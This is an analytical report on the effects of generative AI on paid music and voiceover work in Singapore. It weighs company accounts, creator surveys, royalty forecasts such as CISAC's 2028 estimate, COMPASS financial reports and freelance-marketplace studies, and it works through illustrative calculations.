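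Public reaction has had little to do with the music. In 2025 some people praised Neo's courage in using AI, while others asked whether it was disrespectful to generate the image of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's late founding prime minister. In August 2026 the new song became part of a wider argument about AI in National Day material. Kelvin Kao, founder of the agency Protocol, told Marketing-Interactive that "all three instances" of such work lacked taste. The article discussed Neo's song, a short film called *Bersama Majulah* and a banner on the Kampong Chai Chee estate, which came down after residents noticed incorrect flags and malformed hands.

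The media-monitoring firm CARMA counted 271 online conversations about AI and classed 54 per cent as positive, 37 per cent as neutral and 9 per cent as negative. It found that 92.2 per cent of the negative conversations mentioned the National Day Parade. CARMA must have used a different count or some weighting for that figure, because 9 per cent of 271 is 24 or 25 conversations, and no whole number out of either gives 92.2 per cent. The complaints were mainly about visible errors, poor quality and a lack of human oversight. Most of the criticism was not about the tune, perhaps partly because a wrong flag is easier to point out than a dull melody.

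### A human theme song for an AI film

The loudest complaints that month were about two AI-generated films, which viewers called "AI slop". The Malaysian outlet Business Today sided with the viewers in *Singapore's AI Films Spark Rightful Backlash* (2026). However, it also reported that one of the films, *Bersama Majulah*, in which a spore outbreak turns people at a National Day Parade into zombies, has a theme song by the local musician Dharma Sadasivan.

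The credit does not show what Sadasivan earned or whether he used AI himself. But Edenstone, the studio behind the film, chose to work with a named musician when it could have generated a song. Filming a zombie attack on a parade with actors and conventional effects would have cost far more than most makers of short films can raise. Without AI there would probably have been no film and no theme song to write, so if Edenstone paid Sadasivan, AI created a music job.

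### Wubble

Wubble, a Singapore company that sells AI music to businesses, competes with studios more directly. Anand Roy, who spent almost two decades at Disney, founded it with Shaad Sufi in 2024. It has generated music for companies including Microsoft, HP, L'Oréal and NBCUniversal, according to the Fortune profile *Singapore-based startup founder Anand Roy thinks generative AI can help fix* (Ang, 2026). The Taipei Metro plays Wubble's tracks to commuters.

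Wubble's entry in a company directory kept by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the media industry, also names Disney, Starbucks and Warner Discovery. The entry reads like Wubble's own sales copy and advertises personalised music for businesses "at a fraction of current costs", for use in marketing videos, shops, games and training videos (IMDA, 2025).

A list of famous clients does not show how much each one buys or whether it dropped a composer. Much of the work Wubble describes is background music, so library composers may be the first to lose work. Marketing videos are more likely to have used commissioned music. Without AI music, the Taipei Metro could have commissioned a piece, used a library track or played nothing.

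#### The argument that licensing was already broken

Roy defends the business by arguing that the old system was failing anyway. At Disney he saw many licensing deals collapse because of paperwork, cost and complexity, and he told Ang that established music companies had little motivation to simplify things. He also argues that streaming pays artists so little that it works only for the most famous.

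If a deal was going to collapse, nobody loses a fee when the client generates a track instead. This argument is fair for well-known recordings, where a client may need permission from several owners. It is weaker for commissioned music, because a studio can write something new and supply all the rights in one contract. Library music had also simplified licensing long before Wubble existed. Low streaming income gives musicians more reason to value advertising work, so it hardly supports automating that work.

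#### What musicians get for training recordings

Wubble pays musicians directly for the recordings it uses to train its model. For Latino hip hop, Roy says, the company would ask a studio in Buenos Aires or Rio de Janeiro for ten hours of music and negotiate a one-time payment, in effect a buyout. He says the rates are higher than those of streaming services. He concedes that a single payment is not a perfect solution and says he is exploring other ways to compensate musicians, possibly using blockchain.

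This is new paid work, since nobody ordered ten hours of Latino hip hop for training before such models existed, but it is unlikely to pay as well as advertising. The hypothetical studio with ten jobs a month at S$5,000 each would finish one hour of music a year if every job produced thirty seconds. It would take ten years to make ten hours and would charge S$6 million at its usual price, and a young start-up is surely paying nothing close to that. Some discount is reasonable, because training recordings need no client revisions and don't have to match a film. But the payment comes once, while the model can keep producing tracks for as long as Wubble runs it. The money may also go to musicians in Rio while a studio in Singapore loses the client.

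Paying for recordings also has a commercial advantage. David Gunkel, who teaches communication studies at Northern Illinois University in the United States, told Ang that a company that pays and credits the artists behind its training data will not be sued. His claim is probably too strong, but legal safety matters for studios because they can offer cautious clients cleared rights, which many AI services cannot.

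#### The voiceover product

The voiceovers that Roy had promised Ang by the end of January 2026 arrived about on time. According to Wubble's *Changelog* (2026), the company released its beta version, which generates music, sound effects and voice content, on 2 February. On 11 May it expanded its speech tools, including dialogue between several speakers and dubbing into other languages. Customers can also save settings for mood, style and instruments so that a brand sounds consistent across videos.

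A Singapore business could therefore buy both music and voiceovers, a studio's main products, from the local AI company Wubble more than four months before the studios described their shrinking budgets to CNA. The timing suggests that Wubble may have taken some of the studios' work, but foreign services already sold both products, and there is no direct evidence that the studios' clients went to Wubble.

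Wubble has since become easier to come across. HP agreed to take up to 5 per cent of the company as Wubble meets five milestones, according to *HP backs Wubble.ai for AI audio on its PCs in Asia* (Salivio, 2026). Buyers of selected HP computers and gaming accessories get three months of Wubble free, in an initial rollout covering Singapore and seven other Asia-Pacific markets. Many of these buyers would never have contacted a studio. HP had also taken Wubble into its start-up programme, so HP's presence on Wubble's client list is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected company's would be.

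### BandLab and the case for assistance

Kuok Meng Ru, founder of the Singapore company BandLab, told The Straits Times in July 2025 that great artists "should always be human". BandLab's online platform for making music, which has over 100 million registered users, offered SongStarter, which suggests musical ideas for a user to develop, and tools for chores such as removing background noise. Unlike Suno, it did not generate finished music on its own.

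Kuok said that users complete the songs they begin with SongStarter 80 per cent more often than other songs. If people finished 10 per cent of other songs, they would finish 18 per cent of SongStarter songs. The tool may not be the cause, since people who go looking for an idea may be more determined to finish. Still, the figure suggests that BandLab's AI mostly adds songs by amateurs, who would not have hired a studio for them.

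BandLab also has a business reason to side with musicians, because they are its users and Kuok's group owns the instrument chain Swee Lee. The line between assisting people and replacing them is less clear than his account implies. A tool that removes background noise for a songwriter may take away an hour's work that an engineer could have charged for.

### Studios that use AI for part of the job

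Chai Yee Wei, a film-maker who founded the Singapore post-production company Mocha Chai Laboratories, told Lui in January 2025 about several uses of AI in sound. These uses affect paid work in different ways.

| What Mocha Chai does with AI | The usual alternative | Probable effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a performer's voice into a dog's bark or whine | A sound library, or a patient dog handler | Little loss, and a person still performs the sound |
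| Generates the rustle of clothing | A Foley artist, who performs everyday sounds in time with the picture | Replaces part of that artist's job |
| Cleans up noisy dialogue | The actor returns to record the line again | Removes some recording sessions |
| Recreates an absent actor's voice for new lines | The production waits for the actor or drops the lines | Removes a session fee, unless the actor charges for permission |

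In every row, Mocha Chai keeps the client and a freelancer bears any loss. Chai said he would need an actor's permission to use the actor's voice, so the actor may at least be able to negotiate a payment. The company also used AI to show clients instant visualisations during pitches and change them in the meeting, which might win it extra work.

Han's rule is that AI has failed if his staff spend more hours fixing its output than they would have spent doing the work themselves. Early in 2025, his animation studio used AI mainly in pre-production. The rule also suits music studios, but the result changes as the models improve, so a studio that rejected AI backing vocals in 2025 may have good reason to try them again.

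Engineers in Britain describe similar choices. In the What Hi-Fi? article *We discount our own emotional and experiential life at our peril*, Jake Murray, who manages Strongroom Studios, describes a friend who makes dance music and used Suno for a sung melody. No singer performed it and no engineer recorded or mixed it, so three or four people who might have been paid were not. The friend wanted a vocal in any case, so this is a fairly clear case of AI replacing paid work if he releases the track. Strongroom itself uses Anthropic's Claude to organise its list of past recordings, which used to take new employees weeks. Murray says nobody would have wanted that job, but it is also paid work that AI now does.

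### Selling what the generators lack

A studio can instead sell what a subscription leaves out, such as live players, local voices, direction and cleared rights. Two of the British engineers do something similar. Izzy McPhee will not master AI-generated songs, and Charlie Francis says his clients value his instincts and experience most. But both mainly serve recording artists, who probably care more about these things than a company ordering music for a training course does.

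Singapore has some demand for local voices. A YouTube viewer of *Trace Project*, the other AI film in the August dispute, complained that its actors spoke with American accents, although the story follows a young man from Singapore's public housing. A studio with the right voice actors could have fixed that. But AI is also being used for this work. In *Singapore is Already 61*, an AI voice sings a Hokkien expression for getting married, and Wubble offers dubbing in several languages. A studio may find it easier to sell the judgement of someone who can hear when a line sounds wrong than to sell voice work in a particular language.

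Directing the AI model looks more promising for studios. Neo had to work to get the melody he wanted from the model, and a marketing manager with less patience might pay a studio to do that. This would keep the studio in business, at a lower fee and with fewer musicians. Live players make most sense when the client wants an audience to see the performance, such as at a product launch. Cleared rights remain useful for television, which the cheaper ElevenLabs plans exclude, but Wubble is also trying to reassure companies about rights.

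Published reports do not appear to name any Singapore music studio that has closed or cut staff because of AI since 2025. The best-documented reorganisation is a partnership among three film production companies. As part of it, Wave Films founder Jerry Koedding also became an executive producer at Shooting Gallery Asia, one of his partners, according to Marketing-Interactive.

The lack of reported closures is only weak evidence that music studios are coping. A small studio can give up its recording room, stop hiring its regular singers and keep operating under the same name from the owner's flat. Its clients might not notice, and the singers would have no single event to report.

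## Surveys of music creators and forecasts of lost income

Surveys can identify singers whose bookings declined even though no studio closed. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured lost work among Singapore's composers, producers or voice artists. The closest ones come from abroad, and most of them measured fear of AI rather than work lost to it.

### Voice actors who report losing work

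BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of voice actors told NAVA, the American voice actors' association, that they had lost work directly to AI in the past year, up from 14 per cent. NAVA collected 1,379 responses to its 2026 survey between 22 January and 22 February, recruiting through social media posts, voiceover groups on Facebook and its own contact list of about 4,000 names.

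The 21 per cent is a share of people, so an actor who lost one phone-menu job counts the same as an actor who lost every client. Some respondents also had to infer the cause, because the work had stopped without explanation.

If NAVA had drawn its 1,379 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But the respondents chose themselves, and that can matter much more. Let q be the share who report a loss in the survey, p the true share among all voice actors, and r the number of times likelier an affected actor is to respond than an unaffected one. Then

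p / (1 − p) = (1 / r) × q / (1 − q)

If affected actors were twice as likely to respond as unaffected ones, the true share would be about 12 per cent. If they were half as likely, perhaps because many had left the trade and its Facebook groups, it would be about 35 per cent.

The rise from 14 to 21 per cent is probably more reliable than either figure, since a constant bias would affect both years. But interest in AI has grown, and affected actors may have become more likely to respond. If their response rate rose by about 60 per cent relative to everyone else's, that alone would explain the whole increase.

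PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, whose response rate shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Of an estimated 3,000 members, 600 responded, and 58 per cent of those, or about 348 people, reported losing work. The share for the whole association could range from 12 per cent, if none of the other 2,400 members had lost work, to 92 per cent, if all of them had, though the true figure is surely well inside that range. The respondents also reported that their income had risen 10 per cent in a year, so people can lose jobs to AI and still earn more overall.

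The closest equivalent to NAVA's survey in the Asia-Pacific region is *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), an anonymous web survey by the Australian Association of Voice Actors (AAVA). The association says at the start of the form that it will use the answers to inform the Australian government of the industry's "specific needs and genuine concerns". Actors whose work has not changed have less reason to respond, and respondents know which answers would help the association's campaign.

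In a 2026 submission to the government, the Australian Association of Voice Actors wrote that generative AI had already taken many jobs in regional radio, internal corporate videos, e-learning and on-hold messages. Singapore studios sell similar everyday voiceover work. The association gave no count of lost jobs, so this is its own judgement of the market. It also wrote that many of Australia's successful voice artists learned their craft on this cheap work, which a count would not show.

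### Surveys that measure fear

Societies that collect royalties for composers run larger surveys, but mostly ask about the future. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026) reports the results from PRS for Music, the British counterpart of COMPASS. SAMRO (2026) surveyed composers and performers in southern Africa. The German society, GEMA, and its French counterpart, Sacem, published a joint study in 2024.

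| Survey | Respondents | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS for Music, Britain, 2026 | Over 2,630 members | Whether they worry about competition from AI-generated music | 79 per cent worried, up five points since 2023 |
| PRS for Music, Britain, 2026 | Same | Whether AI has the potential to harm creators' livelihoods | 76 per cent agreed |
| SAMRO, South Africa, 2026 | 502 members | "Does AI pose a threat to Music Creators' livelihoods?", from 1 to 5 | 65 per cent chose 4 or 5 |
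| GEMA and Sacem, Germany and France, 2024 | Members of both societies | Whether AI will deprive them of income and threaten their future | 71 per cent believed so |

None of the 18 questions SAMRO asked its members was about work already lost, so a composer who has never lost a job could reasonably give the worried answer to every one.

SAMRO asked whether AI could also create opportunities, and 51.2 per cent said yes. If all 502 members answered both questions, at least 16 per cent both rated AI a serious threat and expected opportunities from it. A composer could reasonably hold both views if AI helps them finish jobs faster but clients also use it to avoid hiring anyone. In the same survey, 34.3 per cent said they had used Suno.

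Surveys closer to Singapore have the same limitation. MEAA's *Government urged to act on AI and stop theft* reports that 93 per cent of more than 700 Australian actors, crew members, musicians and journalists surveyed wanted more government intervention to regulate AI. This shows support for a policy among a group that includes musicians but is not limited to them. University researchers have less to gain from an alarming answer than a union does. In *Global musicians face the same ‘streaming paradox’, new study finds*, Prey and de Rijk (2026) surveyed about 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea, the only Asian country of the five. They focused mainly on streaming and how musicians spend their time, but also found that Dutch musicians were the most concerned about AI-generated music flooding the platforms.

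Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World* describes a British report on generative AI with evidence from more than 10,000 creators. The Stage calls the report a compilation of several organisations' data, so the creators did not all answer the same set of questions. According to The Independent, the Association of Photographers is one of the five bodies behind the report, and its members' answers may well be in the total. Treating the photographers' survey as separate evidence from *Brave New World* could therefore count the same people twice.

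### How forecasters estimate lost income

Worry and reported losses do not translate directly into money. Forecasters usually divide income into streams, estimate what each stream would be worth in some future year without AI, assume what share of it AI will replace, and add up the losses. In symbols,

L = R₁s₁ + R₂s₂ + … + Rₙsₙ

where L is the total loss, each R is the income expected from one stream without AI, and each s is the share of that stream that AI takes.

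A hypothetical Singapore composer would earn S$80,000 in 2028 if AI music did not exist, half of it from online advertisements and corporate videos.

| Income stream | Income without AI | Low assumption | Middle assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertisements and corporate videos | S$40,000 | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Television campaigns | S$20,000 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
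| Library music | S$10,000 | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Royalties | S$10,000 | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Total loss | | S$9,000 (11 per cent) | S$22,000 (28 per cent) | S$39,000 (49 per cent) |

None of the three sets of assumptions is absurd, yet the largest loss is more than four times the smallest. The assumption about online work, the largest income stream, affects the total most. Raising the assumed share for online work by ten percentage points adds S$4,000 to the loss, while the same change for library music adds only S$1,000. Even a large error in the library music share would therefore have little effect on this composer's total.

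The basic method also leaves out price cuts on the remaining work. Suppose a composer loses 30 per cent of online jobs to AI, and clients use the threat of AI to get 20 per cent off the rest. The composer keeps 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of the original income from that stream. The loss is 44 per cent, not the 30 per cent in the middle column. Since the Singapore studios complained to CNA about budgets, a forecast for them would need to include both lost jobs and price cuts.

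### The CISAC forecast for 2028

CISAC, the world federation of authors' societies, commissioned the best-known forecast of this kind from the consultancy PMP Strategy. In *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), CISAC announced that 24 per cent of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, along with 21 per cent in film and television. CISAC, which represents over five million creators, also urged policymakers to safeguard their rights.

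PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) uses the method above. The consultants took the royalties that societies collect, projected each source to 2028 and applied a loss rate. They assumed that AI would take up to 30 per cent of royalties from digital sources, 22 per cent from television and radio, 22 per cent from live and background music, and 21 per cent from CDs and video. The projected loss came to about €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

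The loss rates came from interviews and workshops with royalty societies and industry experts. PMP Strategy spoke to about 50 people in music and film, including some from technology companies, between July and September 2024, and checked its assumptions with the societies and CISAC's team. It describes its view as independent and does not guarantee the conclusions. The societies that helped set the rates would benefit politically from high ones. The 30 per cent figure may still be right, but it was an informed opinion that nobody had yet been able to check against lost royalties.

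The estimate may also be too low. PMP Strategy wrote in 2024 that the output of consumer song generators was still limited compared with commercial music. Suno has since replaced its models, and the people interviewed that summer could not have heard its v6 model.

#### What the 24 per cent refers to

PMP Strategy's chart shows that without AI, creators' royalties would have grown from about €10 billion in 2023 to about €16 billion in 2028. With AI, the 2028 figure would be €4 billion lower, at about €12 billion, which is still more than in 2023. Royalties for creators as a group would grow by about 4 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent. The "24 per cent at risk" is measured against the 2028 figure without AI, but readers who see it in a headline will probably imagine a fall from today's income.

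The €4 billion is also much smaller than the €16 billion that PMP Strategy expected AI-generated music to be worth in 2028, partly because composers and songwriters receive only a small share of what listeners and businesses pay for music. In 2023 they received about 8.2 per cent of streaming revenue. PMP Strategy expected generated music to take about €10 billion of streaming revenue from human-made music. Creators' share of that would be roughly €0.8 billion, close to PMP Strategy's estimate of €0.9 billion for their streaming losses.

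For a Singapore studio, the main problem with PMP Strategy's 24 per cent figure is that it covers neither commissioned music nor voiceovers, the studio's main products. On the music side, PMP Strategy counted only royalties that societies collect, not fees for commissioned music. It also excluded voice cloning from the music forecast because that mostly concerns performers' rights. PMP Strategy did expect AI to replace some commissions for lower-budget films and games by 2028, but it did not estimate the lost fees.

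#### The figure for library music

PMP Strategy also estimated that AI-generated music would account for around 60 per cent of music libraries' revenues by 2028. This is a market share, so composers' loss of income would also depend on how much the market grows or shrinks. For example, if the library market stays at €100 million and AI takes 60 per cent, composers' tracks earn €40 million, a fall of 60 per cent. If cheap generated tracks attract new customers and the market grows to €150 million, composers' tracks earn €60 million with the same AI share, a fall of 40 per cent.

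If a generated track sold for a fifth of the price of a composer's track, AI would need to supply about 88 per cent of the tracks sold to earn 60 per cent of the revenue. Even with some growth in the market, composers who write for libraries would face a much worse outlook than the 24 per cent average.

PMP Strategy forecast that generated music would have a 57 per cent share among business customers as a whole, including advertisers, shops and social media, in 2028, but only 20 per cent in traditional streaming. The consultants reasoned that businesses want to cut costs and need background music quickly and in volume. This fits what Edmund Lam and Wang Xuan have said about the work most at risk.

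#### Whether events are following the forecast

No one seems to have published a full update of the forecast. In November 2025, GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) warned that unlicensed AI could divert up to 25 per cent of creators' royalties. According to HODL FM, UNESCO's 2026 report on cultural policy gives the same 24 and 21 per cent for 2028, so it adds no new evidence.

Other societies have published similar forecasts. GEMA and Sacem estimate that 27 per cent of creators' revenue is at risk. APRA AMCOS, the society for Australia and New Zealand, puts the figure at 23 per cent if governments do not make licensing mandatory, and was still citing it in June 2026 (Noise11, 2026). These estimates offer limited confirmation, because the consultancy Goldmedia produced both and all these forecasts come from consultants working for royalty societies. APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music*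 combines its projections with a survey of 4,274 member songwriters, composers and publishers, conducted in May and June 2024, according to Limelight. A survey that large is good evidence of what creators think, but it cannot show what share of their income AI will take four years later.

Actual royalty collections have kept growing. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that CISAC's member societies collected a record €15.5 billion across all the arts in 2025, up 11.3 per cent. A new American member, The Mechanical Licensing Collective, accounted for about 52 per cent of the increase. Without it, growth would have been around 5.4 per cent, a little slower than the year before.

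So far, royalties from each source fit the forecast poorly. PMP Strategy expected the heaviest losses in digital royalties, but they rose 27.9 per cent, though much of that increase came from the new member. Live and background royalties rose 7.7 per cent. Television and radio royalties fell by about 3 per cent, but audiences have been leaving broadcasting for years, so AI may not be the cause. Total music royalties were roughly €14 billion in 2025, already above the €12 billion or so that PMP Strategy's chart implies for 2028 with AI, perhaps because its starting figure was too low.

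The forecast could still be right, because royalties might have grown faster without AI, and PMP Strategy expected most of the losses in later years. Commission fees could also collapse while total royalties rise, because the total doesn't include them.

Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) suggests the opposite, reporting that almost 40 per cent of releases in July 2026 used AI. But this figure isn't directly comparable with PMP Strategy's forecast, which covers shares of revenue and counts only fully generated music. A singer's track with an AI-written bass line would be in the 40 per cent but not in the forecast. Many of the July releases may also have hardly any listeners.

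In the United States, a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* found little sign so far that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' pay. The study used workforce surveys by Gallup, which explains that the researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or assist with. This measure suits composers poorly because the tools that compete with them generate sound, so a composer could score low on exposure to language models and still lose work to Suno.

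### Whether cheaper music creates new work

Some economists would object to multiplying existing income by a loss rate, because this treats the amount of music that clients want as fixed. People usually buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. A noodle stall that could never afford a jingle can now have one, and an advertiser that used to make one video a month may make ten. Some of these new customers might later pay a studio for a tune that nobody else can use.

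The argument depends on how much more they buy. If the average price of a job falls by a fraction x and the number of jobs grows by a fraction g, total spending is multiplied by

(1 − x) × (1 + g)

Spending rises only if this is greater than 1, which requires g to be greater than x / (1 − x). The number of jobs therefore has to grow by a larger percentage than the price falls. The invented studio whose fees fell by 60 per cent needed 25 jobs a month instead of 10 to keep its revenue, and a whole market would need the same percentage increase to keep spending level.

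Even if AI increases total spending on music and voiceovers, studios gain only if people do enough of the added work. In a hypothetical market, clients order 100 jobs a year at S$5,000 each, and studios do all of them, earning S$500,000. AI then brings the average price down to S$2,000 and clients order 300 jobs, so total spending rises by a fifth to S$600,000. If studios do 60 of those jobs at the old price and AI services do the other 240 at S$1,250 each, the studios earn S$300,000, 40 per cent less than before.

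PMP Strategy expected AI services to bring in €1.4 billion of new streaming spending in 2028, on top of the €10 billion that generated music would take from human-made music. New spending would therefore make up only about 12 per cent of AI's streaming revenue. Like the loss rates, this share is an assumption, and it could be higher if people will pay well for personalised songs, such as songs for their own birthdays. But streaming listeners already have almost unlimited music for a fixed monthly price, so they are probably less responsive to cheap music than a small business that has never bought any.

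Online video is the nearest thing to a test of the argument for studios, since it has created huge demand for short pieces of music. *In Sync: Music and Video 2026* (Berklee, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors, mostly to learn where the music in videos comes from. It found that social platforms had overtaken traditional music libraries as the main source. Meta, for instance, has offered its users a free library of audio clips since 2017. Much of the new demand therefore seems to have gone to music already in the apps, and a generator built into the same apps would be just as convenient.

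## Market records of music work, royalties and jobs

Accounts and job postings record what clients bought, while surveys and forecasts depend on what people remember or expect. But hardly any accounts or postings cover the fees that Singapore studios charge. The most detailed local data come from COMPASS, whose income was still at a record high in 2024.

### COMPASS's record year

COMPASS's *Financial Report 2024* (2025), which KPMG audited, gives licence revenue of S$45.4 million, up 1.6 per cent from 2023. Interest and other income brought the total to S$48.3 million. COMPASS allocated S$44.2 million of this to its members as royalties, up 1.8 per cent.

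Much of the revenue came from unusual payments. COMPASS credited its record revenue partly to settlements of arrears by StarHub, a Singapore pay-TV and telecoms company, and by Disney+. It also reported a 200 per cent rise in digital licensing and a 75 per cent rise in permit revenue, the latter thanks to concerts by stars such as Coldplay and Jay Chou. Worldwide, digital royalties rose only 11.2 per cent that year, according to GEMA.

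Non-broadcasting revenue doubled to more than S$31 million, while total licence revenue hardly changed. If both figures use the same categories, broadcasting revenue must have fallen from about S$29 million to S$14 million. The 2023 broadcasting figure may have included large backdated payments, since the Copyright Tribunal upheld COMPASS's pay-TV charges that year. A few big licensees can change the accounts by S$15 million, so a fall in royalties for composers of advertising music would be very hard to see.

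COMPASS expected revenue of around S$40 million in 2025, 12 per cent below its 2024 licence revenue. The end of one-off settlements could by itself explain such a fall, even if AI had no effect. In March 2026, COMPASS's *Annual Reports* page still listed 2024 as the latest year. Those accounts end almost eighteen months before the studios spoke to CNA.

Royalties also reach members late. COMPASS allocated S$44.2 million to its members in 2024, and the amount it owed them rose from S$92.0 million to S$113.3 million. If nothing else changed the balance, it paid out about S$22.9 million, roughly half of the year's allocation. COMPASS blames the backlog on rights split among several owners, requests from overseas societies to exclude works, and poor data on what people played. It did not finish distributing Spotify royalties for 2015 to 2018 until mid-2025. A songwriter could therefore have been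 paid in 2025 for listening that took place long before clients could buy AI jingles.

The accounts also don't show what a typical local composer earns. The 2024 allocation averages about S$13,000 for each of COMPASS's 3,392 members, but the members include music publishers, and much of the money from a Coldplay concert presumably goes to songwriters abroad.

### Why royalties can rise while commissions fall

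A composer can earn both a commission fee and performance royalties from the same jingle. COMPASS's *Commissioning Agreement and the Right of Usage of the Musical Work* (2016), a standard contract with blanks for the names and the fee, separates the two. The client pays the composer an agreed sum and may then reproduce, publish and use the work in Singapore. The fee does not cover public performance, because the composer has already assigned that right to COMPASS.

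The Intellectual Property Office of Singapore's guide *Collective Management Organisations (CMOs)* lists COMPASS among the bodies that collect fees for the use of existing works. A studio, by contrast, earns its fee when a client commissions new music. The singer, voice actor and engineer on a jingle receive nothing from COMPASS unless they also helped to write it.

Suppose a composer writes ten jingles a year for S$2,000 each, and each earns S$300 a year in royalties for five years. Clients then switch to AI and order only four jingles a year. At the same time, COMPASS negotiates better terms with a broadcaster, which raises the annual royalty on each jingle to S$360.

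| Year | New jingles | Fees | Jingles still earning royalties | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | S$20,000 | 50 | S$15,000 |
| First | 4 | S$8,000 | 44 | S$15,840 |
| Second | 4 | S$8,000 | 38 | S$13,680 |
| Third | 4 | S$8,000 | 32 | S$11,520 |
| Fifth | 4 | S$8,000 | 20 | S$7,200 |

In the first year the composer's fees fall by 60 per cent while royalties rise by almost 6 per cent. Royalties fall later, as the older jingles go off the air. Five years is a long time for an advertisement to run. If each jingle ran for three months, royalties would drop almost as soon as orders did, though COMPASS's backlog might still delay when the drop appeared.

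Royalties can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to commissions. COMPASS had revenue of more than S$28 million in 2019, after 25 consecutive years of growth, according to COMPASS's *2019 Annual Report* (2021). The next year it collected slightly less than S$14 million. COMPASS's *2020 Annual Report* (2025) attributes the fall to the pandemic, when Singapore imposed an eight-week lockdown and then kept concerts, discos and karaoke clubs closed. Composers working at home could still have written as many jingles as before.

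AI may eventually reduce COMPASS's collections directly. A shop that plays only generated music might decide that it no longer needs a COMPASS licence, and the society would then lose a fee even though no studio had lost a commission. The loss would appear first in revenue from shops, restaurants and similar premises, which the audited accounts do not report separately.

### Official company counts and a fee guide

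The *SCS 2022 Report* (2022), a set of cultural statistics from Singapore's Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth (MCCY), shows that the number of music companies fell by 44 per cent, from 1,879 at the end of 2016 to 1,061 at the end of 2021, while the number of all arts and cultural companies fell by 23 per cent.

All of this happened before text-to-music models were a serious option for clients, so blaming AI for the whole difference between a 2016 count and a 2026 count would be a serious mistake.

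Some of the fall may not represent closures. The count dropped by 536 in 2019 alone. In 2021, music lost 290 companies and literary arts 303, while visual arts gained 791, so the ministry may have moved some companies between categories. The arts count also includes businesses that sell instruments or teach classes, as well as recording and publishing companies, so the closure of a piano school lowers the music count as much as the closure of a jingle studio. The count doesn't measure companies' receipts or staff, and it excludes freelance singers without a company.

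Prices are even harder to find. COMPASS's *Recommended Commissioning Fees for Classical / Instrumental Composition* suggests S$250 to S$1,000 for electronic music and S$1,000 to S$2,000 for a symphony orchestra. It does not specify whether these rates are per minute or per work, though S$2,000 would be very low for an entire symphony. The guide covers only composition without lyrics and has no category for jingles. Its fees are recommendations, so they do not show what clients paid.

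### Freelance marketplaces before and after ChatGPT

Online freelance marketplaces record new orders, so their data match studio work more closely than royalties do. Clients post short jobs, freelancers bid on them, and the platform keeps the details. Because most jobs are brief, clients can switch to AI within weeks.

Researchers usually study these records with a method called difference-in-differences, which uses the same logic as comparing studios' online and television fees. They sort types of work by how much of each a new AI tool can do, then compare how demand for the more and less exposed types changed after the tool appeared.

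Suppose that clients on a marketplace posted 1,000 voiceover jobs for training courses a month before good synthetic voices appeared, and 700 a month afterwards. Over the same period, posts for recording sound at live events fell from 400 to 360. If A stands for the exposed work and B for the less exposed work, with 0 for before and 1 for after, then

effect = (A₁ / A₀) / (B₁ / B₀) − 1 = (700 / 1,000) / (360 / 400) − 1 ≈ −0.22

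Event work fell by 10 per cent, so without AI the number of voiceover posts would presumably have fallen by 10 per cent too, from 1,000 to 900. The actual number was 700, which is 22 per cent below 900. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect of AI at 30 per cent.

As with the studios' fees, older records can show whether the two types of work were already diverging. It is harder to check whether voice actors who lose training courses start offering to record events. Their competition would push down fees for events, narrowing the gap between the two types of work, and the comparison would then understate AI's effect on voiceover fees.

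#### What the studies found

The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a comparison of more than three million freelance jobs from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Demand for translation, copywriting and simple programming fell significantly, while AI created new jobs in other areas.

Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* cites two other studies. One found that demand for freelance writers fell by up to 30 per cent, and the other that freelancers highly exposed to AI earned as much as 14 per cent less. Like the studios' 60 per cent, both figures are the top of a range. The first measures demand and the second measures earnings, and a writer who gets fewer articles may make up some of the lost income with other work.

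In a more recent study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used contract data from Upwork, a large American-based marketplace, to examine what clients consider when they hire. They converted each freelancer's profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer could compare skills and experience. They then measured how well profiles and posted hourly rates each predicted which freelancers clients wanted, and compared how these two measures changed around ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less exposure to AI.

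Siddiq and Zhang found that in the more exposed categories, demand came to depend less on skills and experience and more on price. If the same thing is happening in music, skill and experience give a composer less protection against beginners who charge less. That would fit the experience of the Chinese arranger Zhang Guangyi, whose clients began comparing his quotes with the price of AI versions. But the finding does not establish how far fees fell, because clients could become more sensitive to price while the average fee stayed the same.

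None of these headline results gives a separate figure for music, audio or voice work. ChatGPT's release is also an awkward starting point for studying studios, because the original product wrote text. It might have helped voice actors at first, if cheaper scripts led companies to make more videos. A study of commissioned music would need to begin when clients could buy usable generated tracks, and a study of voiceovers when synthetic voices became good enough to use. Those dates are harder to identify, and they may differ by language, since a Mandarin voice could be ready for an advertisement well before a Malay or Tamil one.

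#### The platforms' own figures

Marketplaces also publish their own research, which tends to be optimistic. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* (2025), an analysis of more than 130 categories of work, states that "AI isn't replacing humans". Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), published the same day and also using Upwork data, reported that AI was replacing low-complexity, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. Both accounts can be accurate for the marketplace as a whole, since growth in one category can offset losses in another. The Axios account is more useful to people who do simple voice work, such as recording phone menus, because it identifies the kind of work being replaced.

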